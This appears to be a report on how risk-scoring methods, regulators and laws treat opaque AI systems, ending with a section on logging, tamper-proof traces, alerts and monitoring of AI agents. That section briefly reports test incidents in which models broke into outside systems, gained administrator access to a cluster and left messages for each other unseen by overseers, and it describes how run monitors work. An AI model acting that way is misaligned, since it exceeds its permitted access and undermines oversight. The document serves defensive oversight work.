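Treating these two hazards as equal is hard to defend. The four frequency grades have no assigned probabilities, but suppose "high" means once in ten uses and "very low" means once in 100,000. The second hazard then occurs 10,000 times as often as the first. To make them equal, easy detection would have to prevent almost all of the second hazard's harm, but detection during use can prevent very little of a harm that is instantaneous and permanent. Detection would help only if engineers found the fault before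 release or stopped the system after the first few cases.

Detectability alone has less influence than the whole factor, because the formula adds it to predictability. Changing a localized hazard from easily detectable to latent multiplies the score by 2.5, but the same change multiplies a random hazard's score by only 1.6. In the loan example, an engineer might give wrongful refusals a medium probability, an intermittent duration and a gradual onset, and treat them as latent and random. The score is then 3 × 1.5 × 4 = 18. Lending to a random sample of refused applicants might make the errors easy to detect, which would lower the score to 3 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 11.25. In the FMEA example, the same step cut the score by four fifths.

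The severity factor has a bigger gap, because neither of its components measures how bad the harm is or how many people suffer it. A permanent, instantaneous loss of someone's chat history gets the same severity score as a permanent, instantaneous loss of life. Gradual harm gets the lowest value for speed of onset, although it can be especially hard to notice, as when a lender rejects a few more good applicants from one district every month. Simkin and colleagues define the third factor as the ability to control or detect an event, but no component measures control, even though an operator might detect a fault at once and still be unable to stop it.

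They acknowledge that people may perceive the same risk differently and that the exact size of a single score means little. They want to compare risks across models and types of harm, which is sensible, but the objection to multiplying ranks applies most of all to comparisons.

NVIDIA's example template for recording hazards also gives disinformation an initial score of 49, which the formula can't produce. Each of the two sums in the formula can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. With a frequency of 4, the sums would have to multiply to 12.25, and no pair of those values does. With a frequency of 3 or lower, they would have to multiply to more than 16, which is their maximum. The closest possible scores on either side are 48 and 64. The example is only a template, so the error may have had no practical effect, but anyone who checks a real assessment should recalculate its scores from the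 individual values.

### Hazard scores and model categories

NVIDIA's method scores observability separately for each hazard. This is an advantage because hazards in the same system can differ widely in how observable they are. The bank's staff would notice within minutes if the network stopped responding, but they might never notice if it refused people who would have repaid. A single label such as "opaque" for the whole network would hide that difference.

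NVIDIA gives every model a preliminary category from 1 to 5 before anyone scores its hazards, and observability does not affect that category. The category is the highest of three ratings, for intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The intended use rating is 1 for retail, 2 for financial services, 3 for healthcare and 4 for defence. The autonomy rating runs from 1, for a model that only answers requests, to 5, for an agent that acts without its user's approval.

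By these criteria, the loan network belongs in category 2 because of its use. A traditional scorecard with ten readable weights would belong there too. Engineers working on a category 2 model only have to document their evaluation results. NVIDIA calls for a completed detailed assessment, which includes the hazard scores, only in categories 4 and 5. The loan network might therefore never get an observability score, and the models that do get one are already in the top categories for other reasons.

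One capability criterion is closely related to opacity. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities goes straight into category 5, where an independent committee has to approve its assessment. Simkin and colleagues explain that such models are hard to assess because people can use them in so many situations that their behaviour becomes unpredictable. The developer may be able to lower the category from 5 to 4 by testing the model under well-defined conditions and using technical restrictions to confine it to them, without making its workings readable. The category therefore reflects uncertainty about what a model can do, and a network with a single, well-known task doesn't get a higher category just because nobody can explain how it performs that task.

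### How SaferAI judged the method

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has reviewed NVIDIA's safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. NVIDIA got 11% for risk analysis and evaluation, the third-lowest score, against a median of 17%. Its overall score was 16%, just below the median of 18%.

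They call the scoring formula sophisticated but object that it seems unconnected to risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could cause a particular harm. Without that work, an engineer who enters "low probability" or "hard to detect" has little to base the choice on. They also found no stated limit that a hazard's score must stay below, so NVIDIA isn't obliged to stop anything when a score is high.

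The disinformation template illustrates both complaints. The score falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add a hidden watermark to its output. Stelling and colleagues point out that NVIDIA explains neither how it reached these numbers nor why a remaining risk of 5 is acceptable. The formula makes their complaint stronger than they suggest. It cannot produce a score of 49, and the nearest it allows is 48. If each measure changes only the component listed beside it, the score can fall from 48 to 5 only if blocking toxic prompts moves disinformation from the highest frequency grade to the lowest. Engineers would need very good test results for the prompt filter to justify that change in grade.

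Some of SaferAI's findings are less clear, such as its summary of NVIDIA, which lists robust risk modelling as a strength and a lack of risk modelling as a weakness. The scores also measure what a company has promised in writing, and its engineers may do more or less than that. SaferAI might not want a better version of the observability factor, because its criteria call for companies to state acceptable risk as severity multiplied by probability, with no separate term for detection. If the probability already refers to harm that gets past the checks, as in the example with 50 or 120 uncorrected refusals, a separate term would count detection twice.

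### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of the points is rated Level I, meaning little or no impact. Level II extends to 50%, Level III to 75%, and Level IV covers higher scores. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

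Two of the risk questions concern opacity. One is whether the algorithm will be a trade secret, and the other is whether its process will be difficult to interpret or explain. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat kept both when it revised the questionnaire (*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). They now share a section with other questions, such as whether the algorithm will keep learning during use and whether it takes account of protected characteristics like race or sex.

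That section is worth at most 15 points, or 8.9% of the total, compared with 52 for the section on impact and 55 for the section on data. A secret, inexplicable algorithm that scored all 15 points and none elsewhere would still be in Level I. Because each level covers about a quarter of the scale, opacity can move a system up by one level at most, and only if it is already close to the boundary.

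In an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the two opacity questions made up the whole algorithm section, which was worth 6 of 126 points, so each was presumably worth three. If they still have the same value, their combined share of the total has fallen from 4.8% to 3.6%, even though the section has grown.

The low weight is partly reasonable. The questionnaire is supposed to measure how much a decision affects people, and an unreadable algorithm that sorts office mail doesn't need the same controls as one that decides on asylum claims. The rule for missing information, which both versions contain, is harder to defend. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score.

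This rule is cautious for the safeguard questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It has the opposite effect for the risk questions. A department that never finds out whether anyone can interpret the algorithm in a system it buys gets no risk points for opacity, while one that investigates and finds that nobody can gets the full amount. FMEA teams with the same lack of knowledge would enter a high rating. Departments must complete the form again before the system goes into use, by which time they should know more. The revised questionnaire also lets them answer "unsure" to some questions about data, such as whether the training data is biased, if they explain why, but it doesn't offer that option for the question about interpretability.

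### A random forest for employment insurance

A published assessment shows how much can depend on one answer. Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs employment insurance, has to recalculate benefits when it receives new information about a claim. It has had about 300,000 of these cases a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, it trained a model on old claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change, with staff doing random spot checks.

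The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A single tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether a claim lasted longer than a certain number of weeks, and a person can follow it by hand. A forest often contains hundreds of trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, which makes the majority vote on a particular claim much harder to explain.

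In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department answered "no" when asked whether the process would be difficult to interpret or explain, and so received no points. It also answered "no" when asked whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions when required. The first answer is questionable, because the question covers explanation as well as interpretation, and a system that can't give a claimant any reasons seems difficult to explain. Both answers could still be honest, since officials may know which facts matter most to the model overall even if the software has no function for explaining a single case.

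The department used the older questionnaire and scored 30 points out of 126, or 23.8%, which put the system in Level I. A "yes" to the question on interpretation, if worth three points, would have raised the score to 33, or 26.2%, and put the system in Level II. At Level I, the department needed no peer review and didn't have to notify claimants that it was using the system. The system's inability to produce reasons had no effect on its level. The questionnaire counts that ability as a safeguard, and the department earned 29 of 46 points for safeguards, too few for the deduction whether or not the system could produce reasons. By comparison, connecting the model to other computer systems and drawing on several sources of data each added four points to the risk score.

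The questions about opacity also don't cover how soon anyone would notice a mistake. According to the department, the worst case is that the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more money. That claimant may have no reason to suspect an error, and officers recalculate a closed case only if the claimant asks or a spot check happens to include it. The department reports that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time. This could mean that one in ten of the closed cases is wrong, in which case some people lose money. It could also mean that the model fails to recognise one in ten of the cases it could have closed, which would only leave more work for officers. The department doesn't specify which, and an FMEA team would need to know before it could rate either occurrence or detection.

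Good records can lower a Canadian rating, but only if a department also has enough other safeguards. The insurance system earned 10 of its 29 safeguard points for its audit trail and log of changes, but they made no difference to its level. A trial of software that scores job interviews had a risk score of 33, enough for Level II, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The trial earned 37 safeguard points, just above the 36.8 needed for the deduction, which reduced its score to 28 and put it in Level I. With one fewer safeguard point, it would have stayed in Level II. Results this close to a boundary are easy to misread, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that errors in such scores, or misreadings of them, can create new risks.

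### Where opacity decides the rating

The methods can be compared by imagining a system whose only problem is opacity, with the best possible ratings for everything else:

| Method | What counts as opacity | The most that opacity can do | Result if opacity is the only problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA risk priority number | Faults that the checks miss | Multiply the score by 10 | 10 out of 1,000 |
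| FMEA action priority | Faults that the checks miss | Raise the priority from low to high | Low |
| NVIDIA hazard score | Latent and unpredictable faults | Multiply the score by 4 | 4 out of 64 |
| NVIDIA model category | Nothing directly | Nothing | Category 1 |
| Canada, older version | A secret or hard-to-interpret algorithm | Add 6 of 126 points | Level I |

None of these methods puts a system in the highest tier just because nobody can inspect it. Opacity determines the rating in the action priority tables when a severe failure is rare but possible, and in Canada's questionnaire when a system is close to a boundary between tiers. In the two multiplied scores, it can determine which hazards engineers address first, but it has little effect on hazards that are both rare and mild. This treats the harm from late detection reasonably, since a fault that does almost no damage remains a minor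 problem even if nobody finds it.

The second column matters as much as the numbers, because a system can do well by one definition of opacity and badly by another. A bank with a readable scorecard but no information about the people it refuses would get no points from Canada's two opacity questions, but would deserve a detection rating of 10 in FMEA. A bank with an unreadable network that regularly lends to a sample of refused applicants would get the opposite result. The second bank is in a better position on wrongful refusals, because it can find out how many it makes.

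All of these scores also become unreliable when the assessor has to guess the other ratings. If nobody knows how often a latent, random hazard of maximum severity occurs, NVIDIA's formula gives anything from 16 to 64, depending on the frequency the assessor enters. The assessor should then report the whole range and say which missing fact would narrow it.

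## Which laws and supervisors treat opacity as a reason for stricter rules

Scoring methods mostly guide an organisation's own decisions, but laws and supervisors can give opacity legal consequences. In American medical law, opacity can determine whether a regulator oversees software at all. The EU's new product liability rules make it easier for people to win compensation when an opaque product injures them. Bank supervisors let opacity count towards a model's risk rating, and the EU AI Act requires transparency from systems it classes as high-risk for other reasons. None of these rules puts a system in the top risk category merely because nobody can inspect it.

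### Software that advises doctors in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat disease, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines. It must offer recommendations to a health professional and leave the decision to them. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

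Two of FDA's examples, a program for cancer drugs and one for depression treatments, illustrate the review condition. Both search a database of clinical studies using a patient's diagnosis and demographic details, then give the clinician a ranked list of approved treatments. The cancer program is exempt because it supplies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program doesn't supply the full reports or identify the best matches, so it is a device. The difference depends on what the clinician can see, not on how much harm a bad recommendation would do, since chemotherapy is no milder than treatment for depression.

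In another example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails the review condition because the clinician can't tell which facts from the patient's record it uses, which of them mattered most to the recommendation, or whether the developer tested it on separate data from a representative mix of patients.

FDA recommends that developers give clinicians a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, along with relevant facts about the patient, such as missing inputs, even if the software is complex or proprietary. Clinicians don't have to be able to read a network's weights. FDA names machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, so a neural network could qualify.

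A program's list of the most influential facts may not match what its network computes. FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. These can show whether clinicians understand the list, but not whether it is accurate. A misleading list could help an opaque program escape regulation and give clinicians the misplaced confidence that Mattioli and Pelillo warn about.

Reviewing a recommendation also takes time, so FDA holds that software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails the review condition. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) compares this with FDA's 2022 guidance, which dealt with urgency under a different condition. The new placement makes sense because a clinician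 who must act within seconds can't review even a short scorecard.

Software must meet all four legal conditions to avoid being a device, so software that analyses X-rays is a device even if its workings are easy to review. Being a device doesn't make software high-risk. FDA sorts devices into three classes, and many in the lowest class need no review before sale. Opacity can therefore bring some software under regulation, but it doesn't determine how strictly FDA regulates that software. FDA's guidance on the four conditions isn't binding.

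### Compensation for injuries in the European Union

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product has to compensate people the product injures, even if nobody was careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. This can be very hard when the product is an AI system and the manufacturer holds all the evidence.

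Articles 9 and 10 reduce the difficulty in ways that match the causes of opacity fairly closely:

| Cause of opacity | What a court can or must do |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and presume a defect if it fails to do so |
| Lack of expertise | Require the manufacturer to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost is proportionate |
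| Missing records | Presume a defect if the product lacks logging that safety law requires |
| Complexity | Presume a defect, a causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they allege is likely |

Suppose an AI system that controls an insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous overdose. If her medical records and the pump's dosing history make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over its test results and to compile new documents from existing evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Cofone and Strandburg propose a similar presumption against companies that withhold what they could disclose.

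The rule on complexity goes further because it applies even after the manufacturer has disclosed everything. A court must help a claimant who "faces excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity". In the preamble, the European Union gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This claimant doesn't have to describe the system's characteristics or show how they make the case harder to prove.

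Even if the system is complex, the patient still has to show that a defect, or its role in the overdose, is likely, perhaps with reports of similar overdoses from other users. If her evidence makes it 70% likely that a defect caused the overdose, she would probably lose without the presumption in many EU countries, where courts normally require something closer to certainty. The presumption may add little in Ireland, where civil courts already require only that a claim be more likely than not.

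Opacity can also help the manufacturer. Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, which could be true of a hidden flaw in a large neural network. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the manufacturer knew, so the defence should weaken as inspection methods improve. Member states may also disallow it in some circumstances. The preamble adds that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm from a product it designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour, which suggests that unpredictability alone is a weak defence.

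The directive applies to products that enter the market or first go into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026, so older copies may give a different one. Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary national laws. Products already on the market stay under the previous directive. However, according to the preamble, a system that changes substantially through an update or continuous learning should count as new.

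If a bank's network wrongly refused someone a loan, these rules wouldn't help them, because discrimination and purely financial losses don't trigger liability under the directive. In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate rules to help people get evidence about high-risk AI systems in other kinds of compensation claim, but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules.

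### Bank models in Canada

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks and insurers. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, each institution should rate the inherent risk of its models. The rating determines how often reviewers examine a model, how much documentation it needs, and how senior its approver must be.

Institutions choose their own criteria, but OSFI suggests factors such as portfolio size, the effect on customers, and "model complexity or level of autonomy". Explainability isn't one of its examples. A neural network would get a higher rating for complexity, but a simple formula that its vendor keeps secret might not, even though the bank can't inspect either.

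OSFI deals with opacity more directly at the stage when an institution explains why it wants to use a model. For AI models, staff should consider how much explainability the use requires and the "need for alternative controls, especially for 'black box approaches' or autonomous models". OSFI doesn't define these controls, but for risky models in general it suggests restricting what the model can do, monitoring it more closely, or setting aside capital to cover losses. Reviewers should later check that the model's outputs are explainable enough for their intended use. They may still recommend a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate.

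Such measures don't lower the model's rating, because the rating measures inherent risk. A bank that closely monitors an opaque neural network for loans reduces its residual risk, but the network still needs as much review and documentation as before. But good safeguards can lower a system's rating by a level in the questionnaire the Canadian government uses for its own departments.

Banks often buy models from vendors, and while OSFI was drafting the guideline, several asked it for concessions on black-box models, proprietary techniques, and vendors who refuse to supply documentation. OSFI replied that it had made none, and that each institution must get adequate documents from its vendors. It also refused a grace period for checking vendors' updates after they go live, although a bank may allow limited use of a model before validation is complete.

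This makes the bank responsible for the risks of a vendor's secrecy, even though it may not be able to end that secrecy. A group of large banks can threaten to leave a vendor that won't open its files. A small insurer that uses a model from one of the biggest AI companies has much less bargaining power. Its realistic options are to test the outputs, restrict the model's use, or do without it.

### Bank models in the United States and Britain

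For fifteen years, American banks followed guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced it on 17 April. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance still treats complexity as a risk factor, stating that "Inherent risk increases with model complexity" and with the number and criticality of the model's assumptions. The overall risk also depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. Opacity also matters when a bank checks whether the model's design is sound. A theoretical review works well for some models, but for others the agencies consider it more practical to use measures of interpretability or to compare the model with alternatives. They acknowledge that vendors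 may withhold code, data or methods, but say the bank should still develop an understanding of the model and monitor its results.

One large gap in the new guidance is that it excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers an ordinary neural network that scores loan applications. If the bank replaces that network with a language model that writes out its reasoning and recommends a decision, the guidance no longer applies, even though the language model is probably harder to understand. The agencies still expect banks to apply suitable controls to such tools. In Canada, Guideline E-23 would cover both systems, since OSFI's principles don't depend on the type of algorithm.

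The other gap is enforcement, because the agencies won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance, although they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, so the exclusion may be temporary.

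British supervisors refer to opacity more explicitly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, published its model risk principles (SS1/23). It asks banks to sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity. When assessing complexity, a bank may consider how interpretable, explainable and transparent a model is. It could therefore put an opaque neural network in a higher tier than an interpretable one that does the same job, but it has to decide how much weight to give opacity.

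### How the EU AI Act classifies systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 prohibits a few uses of AI outright and imposes most of its duties on high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law covers and that needs an independent assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if a company intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement or deciding who is creditworthy.

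A system with a listed use can be exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

Opacity is not a criterion in this test. A model that scores loan applicants is high-risk whether or not it is readable, provided that it counts as an AI system under the Act. Being unreadable does not make a music recommender high-risk. Whether a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, falls into the strictest category depends on how capable it is. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

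Opacity influenced which uses the EU AI Act lists as high-risk. Recital 59 explains why many police uses are on the list, and one reason is that suspects may be unable to defend themselves if a system is "not sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented". Recitals give a law's reasons but don't create duties, so a police force can't take its system out of the category by making it transparent.

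### The duties that follow

The Act's main response to opacity is a set of duties for systems already in the high-risk category. The reason given in Recital 72 is "concerns related to opacity and complexity of certain AI systems". Under Article 13, the developer must make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as the bank in the loan example. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. The system must also keep logs.

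A person affected by the decision has a narrower right. Under Article 86, a refused loan applicant can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The bank could explain that the score decided the outcome and that her debts were too high, but it wouldn't have to explain what the network computed.

The Act doesn't specify how much transparency is sufficient. A strict regulator could decide that nobody can properly interpret the output of some neural networks, which would bar those networks from high-risk uses. A lenient one could accept good instructions and accuracy figures for a network that nobody understands. The regulator's interpretation may matter more to a developer than the system's risk category.

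Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, only days before the original deadline of 2 August. These are the new dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets them out:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
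| Systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment substantially delays the duties for opaque systems, though the National Law Review cautions companies against treating it as a general pause in AI regulation. A grace period also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using an opaque network in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid the duties for years.

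The delay also weakens the product liability rules. A court can presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires, but the AI Act won't require logs in the insulin pump until August 2028. Until then, the patient would need to find a logging requirement in another law, or rely on the presumptions about undisclosed evidence and complexity.

### Is classification by use risk-based?

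Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that important parts of the EU's AI Act aren't risk-based, though EU officials describe the Act that way. He supports regulation by risk, but thinks the Act relies too much on broad categories fixed in advance and doesn't weigh a system's risks against its benefits.

Opacity is a good test of this criticism. Suppose one lender uses a readable model and regularly lends to a sample of people it would normally refuse, so it knows how many mistakes the model makes. Another uses an unreadable network and never checks for mistakes. The second lender's system is riskier on either reading of the claim about opacity, because its errors last longer and nobody knows how many there are. Yet both systems are in the same category and subject to the same duties.

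Classifying AI systems by use still has advantages. A company knows what its system is for before anyone inspects it, so it can find out early which duties apply. Opacity is harder to establish, because a system may be opaque to a regulator but understandable to its developer. A test for opacity would also reward developers for adding plausible explanations, even inaccurate ones. Finally, a system's use is a reasonable guide to how much harm it could do, while its opacity is not.

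The Act also leaves room to treat the two lenders' systems differently within the category. Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify and reduce the system's particular risks throughout its life. If nobody can tell when a network makes mistakes, its developer should have to do more to meet this duty than the developer of a readable model. How much more will depend on the technical standards and how regulators enforce them.

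This convincingly defends how systems enter the category, but it doesn't help with harmful systems whose uses aren't on the list. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, though only in areas the Act already covers. When adding a use, it must consider how autonomous a system is and whether people can correct the results, but the criteria don't mention opacity by name.

The exemption for minor tasks is harder to defend because developers decide whether their own systems qualify, although they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. For example, a developer might classify software that summarises the evidence in a case for a judge as preparatory work. But a judge who can't tell what the summary leaves out may rely on it almost completely, and the developer's paperwork wouldn't reveal this. The American rule for clinical software handles this problem better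 because it exempts software only when the professional can review the basis for the advice. A similar condition in Article 6 would deny the exemption to opaque systems in cases where a human check is the reason for the lighter rules.

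## Recording what an AI system does: logs, traces and monitoring

A human reviewer can't assess an AI system's steps unless they were recorded. Good records can also help people notice faults sooner. The operator has to plan these records before the system goes into use, because a run can't be recorded after it has finished.

### Which questions the records must answer

Planning starts with the questions people will ask when something goes wrong. Suppose the bank replaces its loan network with an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling other software. In this invented trace, the agent refuses an application:

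| Field | Question it answers | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | When did this happen, and in what order? | 10:02:11 | 10:02:19 | 10:02:31 |
| Model version | Which system acted? | Lender 7.2 | Lender 7.2 | Lender 7.2 |
| Input | What information did it have? | Application 4471, income €4,000 a month | Income and credit record | Debt ratio and lending policy |
| Tool call | What did it try to do? | Fetch credit record | Divide repayments by income | Issue refusal |
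| Permission | Was it allowed to? | Yes, read-only | Yes | Only with approval |
| Result | What happened? | Repayments of €1,800 a month | 45%, above the limit of 40% | Refusal issued at 10:02:40 |
| Human approval | Who agreed, and when? | Not needed | Not needed | Officer 17, at 10:02:40 |

Permission and result need separate fields because an agent may attempt something forbidden and fail, and the failed attempt is a useful warning. The log also needs times. Officer 17 approved the refusal nine seconds after the agent asked, which is hardly long enough to read the application. Someone who saw only the final decision and the officer's name would think a person had properly checked it.

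### OpenTelemetry's common format

If every supplier has its own names for these fields, the bank can't easily combine their records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names. It calls each timed step in a trace a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and calling an agent, and related conventions cover model calls, document searches and tool use.

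The only fields required in every agent span are the type of operation and the provider's name. Developers must also include the agent's version and the name of the model they requested, if available. Recording the name of the model that answered is only recommended, even though one requested name can refer to several versions. The software leaves out the system prompt and the messages unless a developer chooses to include them.

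A default trace of the loan run might therefore show that a model ran at 10:02:31 and how long it took, but not the income and repayments that explain the refusal. Leaving out content by default protects privacy, but an assessor who hears that a system "uses OpenTelemetry" still has to ask whether it records content. As of April 2026, the agent spans had no standard field for permission or human approval, so the bank would have to add its own.

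The conventions aren't finished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a guide from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 to speed up their development. Their status there is "Development", and they had no official release as of 21 August. Field names may still change, so a bank should store the version of the conventions with each trace. Wang also points out that spans don't appear automatically. A tool's steps are missing from the trace unless someone has set it up to produce spans.

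### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it after sale and during use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a loan agent, so the developer has to work out which events to log.

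Under Articles 19 and 26, the developer and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records financial law already requires. For credit scoring, these duties begin in December 2027.

Some faults stay hidden for longer than six months. In August 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, discovered that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during a test in January. If Anthropic had deleted its records after six months, it would probably have had none left to search. Under the EU's product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A developer that keeps logs only for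 the six-month minimum may lose evidence that either side needs.

ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard that was still a draft in 2025, is meant to specify the details of AI logging. Following such a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the Act only after the European Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Without that listing, developers can use the standard as guidance but have to justify which events they choose to log.

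### Protecting the records from alteration

After a complaint, someone at the bank may want to change a trace. One protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if even one character changes. The software stores each record's code in the next record. If someone later changes the repayments in step 1 from €1,800 to €1,200, that record's new code won't match the one stored in step 2.

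A careful forger could recalculate all the later codes. The bank should therefore regularly send the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, so that the forger's version will conflict with the auditor's copy. This method reveals changes to existing records, but not whether a record was accurate to begin with or whether the software recorded every step.

An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own trace. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents under test gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters. Agents with such access could tamper with any logs stored there, so logs should be kept on a separate machine. Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt a damaged internal service in early July, it erased messages that agents had left there for each other, and the leaders of the response didn't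 know the agents were communicating this way. Copying a system's data before any repair would avoid this loss.

### Setting alerts

Some alerts need only a simple rule, for example that the software should notify someone whenever the agent issues a refusal without approval. Others depend on how often something happens. Suppose the bank receives 200 applications a day and normally refuses 30% of them, or 60. Chance alone makes the daily number vary with a standard deviation of

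$$\sqrt{200\times0.3\times0.7}\approx6.5$$

An alert set at three standard deviations above normal goes off at 80 refusals a day. If a fault adds five wrongful refusals a day, the typical number rises only to 65, so the alert will almost never go off. A running total works better, because the extra refusals grow in proportion to the number of days, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. After 16 days, the fault has wrongly refused 80 people a loan, which exceeds three standard deviations of the total, about 78. Without the running total, the fault might continue for years. The calculation assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same.

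Agents are also difficult to monitor because each step may look harmless even when the whole run is harmful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole runs. According to AI News, one of OpenAI's monitors gives a language model the complete record of an agent's session, including every tool call, and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session ending. This is quick, but the agent has already finished by then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a newer system that checks the model's internal activity as it produces each token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators.

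Someone must also have the authority to act on an alert. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Staff therefore pause the experiment when they are in doubt, which seems right for tests of dangerous abilities. A bank might hesitate to apply this rule to every alert, because false alarms can greatly outnumber real ones when the events being monitored are rare.

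### Reviewing samples

Alerts only catch what somebody thought to define, so people should also review a random sample of runs. If they review a share *s* of all runs, and *k* of the runs are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad run is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If reviewers check a random 1% of runs and ten runs are bad, the chance that they see at least one bad run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

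| Share of runs reviewed | 1 bad run | 10 bad runs | 100 bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 26% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad run they see. If they recognise only half, the 10% chance falls to 5%. Sampling also delays detection. If a fault causes ten bad runs a day, reviewers of a 1% sample need 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then the fault has caused 300.

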